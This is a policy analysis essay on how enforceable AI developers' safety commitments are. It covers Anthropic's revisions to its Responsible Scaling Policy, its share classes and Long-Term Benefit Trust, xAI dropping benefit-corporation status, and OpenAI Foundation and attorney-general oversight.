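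An agreement with a regulator is only hard to escape if the regulator can enforce it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord was voluntary and created no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Basu (2026) concluded in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies would be policing themselves. Breaking the accord might anger the White House, but legally the accord is closer to a promise on a company's blog than to a settlement with an attorney general.

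A company can also ignore a vague promise without changing its wording. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, would rule out very few releases. Anthropic put its specific promises, such as when it would stop training, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which can be changed without a shareholder vote. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

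California's SB 53 has made silent changes riskier since January 2026. A large developer that materially changes the safety framework required by the law must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can still legally weaken the framework. Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary.

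### Becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one

A Delaware company becomes a PBC by amending its charter. The board proposes the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. The company can drop its PBC status the same way, without a regulator's permission.

Both steps used to be harder. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required approval from two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock for a company to become a PBC. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) adds that the two-thirds rule also covered changes to the stated benefit and mergers into companies that were not PBCs. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* explains that the 2020 amendments cut the requirement to a simple majority, both for becoming a PBC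 and for ceasing to be one. A charter can still require a larger vote.

Suppose a PBC has 100 million voting shares and its founders own 52 million. Under the old rule, they needed nearly 15 million more votes to drop PBC status. Now their own votes are enough if the board agrees. They could also keep the status and replace a demanding public benefit with an easier one, which would probably attract less attention.

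Lawmakers had a reasonable motive for the change. According to Goodwin, some companies had avoided becoming PBCs because investors feared the two-thirds rule would make the business harder to sell. Shareholders who opposed a conversion could also demand that the company buy their shares for cash at fair value, a right that JD Supra suggests had put some companies off. The amendments removed that right too. The reform made it easier to start a PBC, but it made the status a weaker sign of lasting commitment.

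### How xAI gave up its status

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report on the company's impact.

xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings found by a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to Dailymotion's summary of the CNBC report, xAI never published an impact report. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court papers that accused OpenAI of betraying its mission.

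The records had been public the whole time, but a private company doesn't have to announce such a change publicly, and hardly anyone checks a state's corporate filings without a reason. A listed company would find it much harder to do this quietly because it has to send shareholders the proposed amendment before they vote. Customers and employees of a private developer should check its current charter themselves or ask for a contractual right to advance notice.

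xAI's case is poor evidence about investor pressure. No shareholder is known to have demanded the change, and the company gave no detailed public reason for it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, set out safety levels, each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, points out that Anthropic reserved the right in the same document to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

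Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, including five times that year. In October 2024 it replaced some precise testing rules with more general ones, but kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, then lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to adopt, on the grounds that its models' abilities didn't warrant that protection.

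Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still planned to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It recommended that the industry adopt strong safeguards for more dangerous future models, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, along with nonbinding safety goals that it grades itself on.

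Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to implement alone, and it cited a RAND study that described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

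The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. A critic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, like Ulysses resisting the sirens. He said they had also told him to hold Anthropic to it.

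*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. GovAI's analysis was more sympathetic. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI accepted that no company could solve the problem alone and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But GovAI warned that companies that had copied the original policy might follow Anthropic again.

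Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that it published the change. But the critics are right that the change let management decide whether to pause in the case that matters most, when a model is dangerous and competitors are close behind. Before February 2026, an employee could point to a written rule that called for a pause.

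### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version still required safeguards for highly capable models, but added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

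OpenAI said it would use this exception only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and checking that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasoned that its strict safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, predicted a race to the bottom and argued that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. The conditions partly address that objection, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. If two companies had clauses like this, each could repeatedly lower its safeguards to just above the other's.

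### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 list ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, along with surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, Google replaced it with principles that had no list of banned uses. The new principles committed the company to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

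Google executive James Manyika and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI, with companies and governments working together on national security. Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning limits it had set for itself. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, thought the company would now probably work on technology that could kill people.

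No shareholder is publicly known to have asked for any of these three policy changes. But Anthropic and OpenAI were private when they made theirs, so an investor could have raised the matter without leaving a public record. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the recent shareholder proposals on AI asked for more oversight.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise can also require a company to be more cautious depending on what its rivals do. In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with similar values if that project came close to building human-level AI first.

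In its RSP, Anthropic makes two promises of this kind to delay a model, both covering models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

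Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are all a month from finishing such a model, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. Anthropic may still pause under the policy, and says it would strongly consider doing so. The policy also includes one useful check, which requires both the board and the LTBT to approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

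Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for slower AI progress and proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to a developer, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Rivals that agree to delay products may break antitrust law.

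Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first voluntary steps toward the other principles, and that it would stop development if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That last statement is a promise to act alone, but he made it in an essay, which he can revise at any time.

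Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company also accepts the evaluators but leaves the rest of the plan to the whole industry. He takes its core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, and says the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. On that reading, investors have bought shares in a company that expects to need the process its chief executive wants the law to slow down. The two positions are compatible if the law slows every competitor, but they give Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down first.

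In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. Outside evaluators could still discover that a company had broken a promise and make that harder to hide, but they couldn't force the company to keep the promise.

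A company is more likely to keep a conditional promise than an unconditional one, because keeping it won't mean losing the market. But if three developers each promise to delay once the other two do, all three can continue at full speed without breaking their promises. For a delay to happen, one of them has to go first, or a government has to make all three delay together.

### Competition or shareholders?

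All three companies cited competition as the reason for their changes. Their shareholders had little power to force those changes, since nobody outside Alphabet could outvote its founders, and investors could not simply elect new boards at Anthropic or OpenAI. This suggests that competition causes much of the pressure that people attribute to shareholders. A developer with no investors would still lose customers and researchers if it fell far behind, and it might lose its influence over how others build AI. Protecting its directors from shareholders would not prevent these losses.

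The best reply, from *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, is that capital markets determine how much a company loses by falling behind. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first policy. It dropped the promise to pause the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. By May 2026 it was worth $965 billion, and the research firm PitchBook calculated that its revenue would have to reach at least $345 billion in 2030 to justify that price. Investors who pay that much are counting on years of rapid growth, so even a short pause threatens the value of their investment.

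A lower valuation directly affects a developer that needs to raise money. At a valuation of $380 billion, raising $30 billion means giving new investors about 8% of the company. If a pause led investors to value it at $280 billion, raising the same amount would mean giving them almost 11%. A developer that could pay for its own computing power would lose sales during a pause, but it would not have to sell a larger stake to survive.

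The timing alone can't show that money caused the policy changes. Valuations rose because the models improved, and better models also made the promised safeguards harder to provide. Anthropic might have rewritten its policy at a much lower valuation. Google is a better counterexample, because Alphabet earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and didn't need new investors when it dropped the weapons pledge. But that pledge differed from a commitment to pause, because it kept Google out of a market without slowing its main business.

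Competition can also reward caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies usually became more interested in the practice. This works best for safety measures that recruits and customers can see. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was public and won it admirers. By contrast, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade more than once, to 1.7 in October 2025, but this did not stop investors from paying far more for the company. Outsiders may not see a decision to delay training, so a developer that wants credit for one has to announce it and explain what it gave up.

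## Assessing Anthropic

Anthropic sold roughly 7% of its stock to the public in November 2026, and the buyers got almost no say over the company. Anthropic (2026) reported an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold only 2% of those shares, so Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The suppliers paid the same price per share for their $26 billion of nonvoting stock.

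Anthropic's listing followed a weaker quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, before it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. If losses continue, shareholders may want faster releases, but they can't vote out the people they would have to persuade.

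### Five classes of stock

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in its October 26 filing. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
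| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or LTBT (a single share) | Elects the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share. Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell its whole stake on the market without reducing the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes the filing's warning to buyers of Class A stock that their votes will usually make no difference to a shareholder decision or a board election.

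The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they hold around a tenth of the company but more than half of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them each with about $4 billion. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away as much as 98% and still help decide how the Founder LLC votes.

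### If founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders directs the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if they can't reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose an activist nominates a director who wants shorter safety tests. Three founders support the candidate, three oppose and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the candidate, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the candidate wins the seat.

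Outside shareholders therefore gain real power when the founders are divided. The founders could plausibly split over whether to delay a valuable model, so their votes protect a safety commitment only while at least four of them support it or agree to defend it.

A founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to Reuters, founders' successors count as members, so the share could outlast the founders. If the share disappeared, Class A holders would control the general vote, including the three board seats filled by that vote. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to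 run it once enough of them have left.

### Seven seats on the board

Most reports say that the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Ortutay describes a weaker majority, in which the trust elects three directors directly and the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

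Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. Anthropic doesn't have to follow that rule because the founders' votes make it a "controlled company".

If the nominating committee objects to the trust's choice, it can send the matter to a vote of employees, who hold Class E stock. This procedure supports Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees also have some power of their own, because the founders can't win the vote without them.

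The seventh director could decide whether Anthropic keeps a safety commitment. If the trust's three directors want to delay a model and the founders' three want to release it, the seventh has the deciding vote. That director could also decide whether the board dismisses the chief executive. The trust benefits from choosing first, but it can count on only three votes.

Employees might well support the founders in such a vote. OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman against their board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees own stock that could lose value during a delay. But many joined because of the company's safety promises, and they know more about its models than outside investors do, so the founders would find it awkward to tell them that a candidate was too cautious.

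### The trust from 2023 to the listing

The trust began with less power than it has now. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the Yale law professor John Morley and co-authors, describes the original design in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. They would also receive advance notice of certain board decisions.

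Trustees have a legal duty to use these powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Nobody outside the company and its shareholders can, so members of the public could not sue trustees who ignored a dangerous release.

In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five, and trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. The original group included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who left in 2024 for a government job. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from that group by the time of the listing.

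Critics on AI safety forums soon questioned whether the trust had any secure power. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not disclosed how large. Amazon and Google already owned substantial stakes. One critic imagined an activist buying enough stock to reach the threshold, replacing the managers with people who would pursue profit, and selling the shares at a gain.

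*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, is about guardians that investors can't control, according to QOSHE's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Fried told Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's independent directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much they hurt Unilever, and that removing them was hard. From that point of view, letting a supermajority of investors end the trust is sensible. But investors with that power could also remove an obstacle to a profitable, dangerous release.

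The listing probably changed who holds this power. If the trust agreement defines a supermajority by votes, outsiders can no longer reach any supermajority without the founders, because Class A shares carry at most 49.9% of the votes. If it defines one by number of shares, large investors such as Amazon and Google may still matter.

The trust agreement would settle whether shareholders can override the trust, but it was still private in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter then in force and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. The post concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit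 whom the trust could choose as directors.

Investors heard about Anthropic's growth before they learned the terms of its trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on October 22 that Anthropic had recently met potential buyers of its stock and that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

### Appointments and empty seats

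The trust has also been slow to use its power to appoint directors. It appointed its first, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. According to Anthropic, it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. loops infers by elimination that the trust's fourth appointee is Chris Liddell, the former Microsoft finance chief.

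On that count, the trust's directors became a majority in April 2026 and lost it on May 22, when Kreps resigned. His seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. Finding a qualified director without a conflict of interest may have taken time, but for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared for its listing, the trust lacked the majority that is supposed to be its main source of power.

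Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that he was lenient toward the company as a trustee. But trustees who might later want a senior job there have a reason not to antagonize its managers, even if they own no stock. A rule against hiring trustees for several years after they leave would reduce that problem.

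The other three trustees at the time of the listing were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Their careers fit that description, though Stubbs has managed large scientific projects and could probably follow a technical dispute. All four trustees would still need independent experts to tell them whether a model's safety tests were good enough.

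### What the filing says about safety and profit

Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A stock. The warning about long-term interests is unusual. Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend caution by arguing that it will eventually pay off, but Anthropic is telling shareholders that some of its decisions may never do so.

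The filing also gives examples of revenue the company has given up. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at cybersecurity work. It also says it has "chosen not to develop certain commercially attractive offerings", including models that generate images and video, so it can use its computing power for research and safety.

Mythos Preview is the better example of a safety commitment, because Anthropic had a finished product and limited who could use it. The decision not to build image and video models also makes business sense for a company that is short of computing power and sells mainly to businesses, so Anthropic might have made it regardless of safety.

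The filing presents safety as an advantage as well as a cost, describing a culture in which safety and the ability to build better models are "mutually reinforcing". Safety can be an advantage in some decisions and a cost in others. Investors should take the warning seriously. It permits the directors to put safety ahead of profit, though it doesn't oblige Anthropic to accept a loss, and it makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned.

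### Could a lawsuit change the decision?

Shareholders with about $2 million of stock can sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit, but they would be very unlikely to make Anthropic drop a safety commitment. The law protects informed decisions, and the board could also cite a charter that names responsible AI development as the company's purpose and a filing that warned buyers about decisions that hurt the stock.

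The same protection would probably cover a board that broke the commitment, as long as it had discussed the safety evidence first. An attorney general also couldn't step in to protect charitable assets, as one could at OpenAI.

### Could an activist win?

Even an activist who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote. They could publish letters and try to lower confidence in Amodei, but the board wouldn't need to offer them a seat to avoid losing an election. This is much stronger protection than Danone or BP had.

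An activist's best chance would be to persuade some of the founders. If four sided with the activist, they could elect its candidates to the three general seats. If the founders deadlocked, the other shareholders could decide the election. A falling share price would make either outcome more likely, particularly if employees were leaving for rivals.

The structure is just as effective against shareholders who want more caution. A campaign like Engine No. 1's at ExxonMobil could not win a board seat at Anthropic against united founders, even if every large pension fund supported it. It might still embarrass the company into explaining itself. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who expects investors' questions to bring out much more information now that Anthropic is public. That would help outsiders notice if the company broke a promise, but it would not give them a way to enforce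 the promise.

### Could a buyer take over?

A hostile bidder could not get control by buying Class A shares. A merger would need the board's approval and a shareholder vote that the founders control. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors also don't have to accept the highest price.

The founders could still decide to sell. At a 40% premium, each founder's stake would be worth about $8 billion more than at the offer price, although most of that gain would go to charity if they kept their pledges. Their three directors would need one more vote to approve a deal, which the seventh director could provide even if the trust's three directors objected.

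According to loops, the charter in force in October required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. That notice would give the trust time to question its directors or replace the three it controls, but the trust could prevent a sale only if a fourth director agreed.

### Could the trust make the board keep a promise?

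The trust is the best candidate for turning Anthropic's permission into an obligation, but its power is indirect. According to Popular AI's account of the filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, but they can't order managers to postpone a release.

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model that had failed a safety test, they could ask their three directors to object and replace any who refused. If the seventh director voted with the trust's three, the board could stop the release by four votes to three. If the seventh sided with the founders, the trust could remove that director only with the nominating committee's consent. Gadinis doubts that the trust could always remove a majority, and Anthropic might release the model before the trust could replace directors.

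New directors could also disagree with the trustees who chose them. The trust can't give directors binding instructions, so one who concluded that the model was safe enough could vote to release it even if the trustees objected.

Stokel-Walker quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier says the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to let the board make the final decision on a dangerous model.

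That gap matters because the trust acts through the board. Managers could release a model before the directors had discussed it, and the trust could respond only after the release. A clause requiring board approval for a defined group of dangerous models would help, as would a duty to send the trustees the test results a fixed number of weeks before release.

### Could the company change its charter?

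Outside shareholders can't rewrite the charter against the founders' wishes. The founders have enough votes to approve an ordinary amendment, but the board has to propose it first. If four directors agreed, the founders could weaken the stated public benefit or give up PBC status, unless the charter gave another class of stock a vote on that change.

Some parts of the charter are harder to amend. Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on amendments that would harm its special rights, so the trust can oppose an attempt to remove its power to elect directors. Employees can vote on certain protections through their Class E stock. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

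These rules protect the trust's board seats much better than they protect any particular safety promise. Those promises are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before rewriting it.

### Founder control and its critics

Anthropic justifies founder control by arguing that its leaders understand both the technology and the reason for caution. In the filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms under their leadership. Sharing the vote among seven people also makes the company less dependent on one person's judgment than Meta or SpaceX is.

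That record is good evidence that the founders will make some sacrifices. It is weaker evidence of how they would decide if Anthropic could lose its position among the leading developers. The same founders led the company when it dropped its promise to pause. Seven colleagues who have worked together for years, including a brother and sister, may also share blind spots.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. Investors have reason to object to these rights because a founder's judgment can become outdated, and because controlling shareholders bear less of the cost of their mistakes as their stakes shrink. Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

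That small stake could help safety in one way, because a founder who expects to give away most of their shares loses less personally when a delay lowers the price. But the few billion dollars they keep is still a lot of money, and they may also want their charitable gifts to be worth as much as possible.

Unequal voting rights are common enough that Anthropic had little trouble selling its shares. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with unequal voting rights have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This may be because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control, so the difference doesn't show that the extra votes caused the returns.

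Founder control can also make a company less careful. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, Ya Libnan notes. Meta's founder had enough votes to ignore those shareholders. Anthropic's founders have shown more interest in safety, but outside investors would be equally powerless if that changed.

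Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studied what directors bargain for when they sell a company, argued in a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* essay that even inventive corporate structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. He added that directors who are independent of investors don't necessarily care about society's interests. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with him what would make safety precautions last when they conflict with profit.

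Tallarita's distinction applies to the trust. Keeping trustees from owning Anthropic stock removes one reason for them to favor a profitable release, but it doesn't give them the technical knowledge to recognize a dangerous model or the willingness to confront seven founders they may admire. In June 2026 the trustees were free to try to fill Kreps's empty seat, but they left it vacant for months.

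## Assessing OpenAI and developers controlled by founders or parent companies

The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, while Anthropic's trust can count on choosing only three of seven directors. Two state attorneys general also have written promises about how OpenAI will treat safety. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company they are supposed to supervise.

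### What the Foundation controls

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a PBC called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. These rights come from a special class of stock, Class N, and don't depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it could sell its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

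The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most kinds of new stock that could vote on directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, lists these requirements.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had previously had a claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits. Both stakes have probably shrunk since the restructuring, because OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, and the new investors may have received about 14% of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, calculated that this would leave the Foundation with 22.3%, worth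 about $190 billion. Microsoft would have about 23% if it bought no new shares.

### A rule that leaves out profit

OpenAI's charter exempts safety and security issues from the usual PBC balancing of interests. The California Attorney General's agreement requires directors to decide these issues based only on the mission, without considering shareholders' financial interests.

In the earlier example of a model that could break into banks' software, the directors of an ordinary PBC could lawfully decide that $500 million of revenue outweighed the risk, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the revenue. This comes much closer to an obligation than anything in Delaware's PBC statute.

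However, OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue, so managers might treat a launch date as a business decision. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, is also so broad that directors could argue that people need the model's benefits soon, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, after including it in every earlier one. The change probably has little legal effect, because directors have to follow the charter, not the tax form.

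The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that, within the company, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. The California agreement promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract that contains it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether managers need the committee's approval for every major release or can go ahead unless it objects.

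### What the attorneys general can enforce

Under OpenAI's contract with California's attorney general, either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both agree in writing. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its own Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter.

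The agreement sets no fine for breaking a promise, and the right to notice does not let the attorney general veto a change. If OpenAI proposed to weaken the mission, the attorney general would have three weeks to review the plan and, if necessary, go to court.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she legally represents the charity's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". She is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes and could sue Foundation directors who neglected the charity's purpose.

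Some of the terms are easier to weaken than others. OpenAI must send California any material amendment to the committee's contract and give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the state's approval for either. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock. An attorney general who thought this betrayed the charity could sue, but would have to persuade a judge.

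### Has the committee stopped anything?

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony partly answers this criticism because it is good evidence that the committee uses its power. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or for how long, so it can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a week to finish some tests or lost months of revenue.

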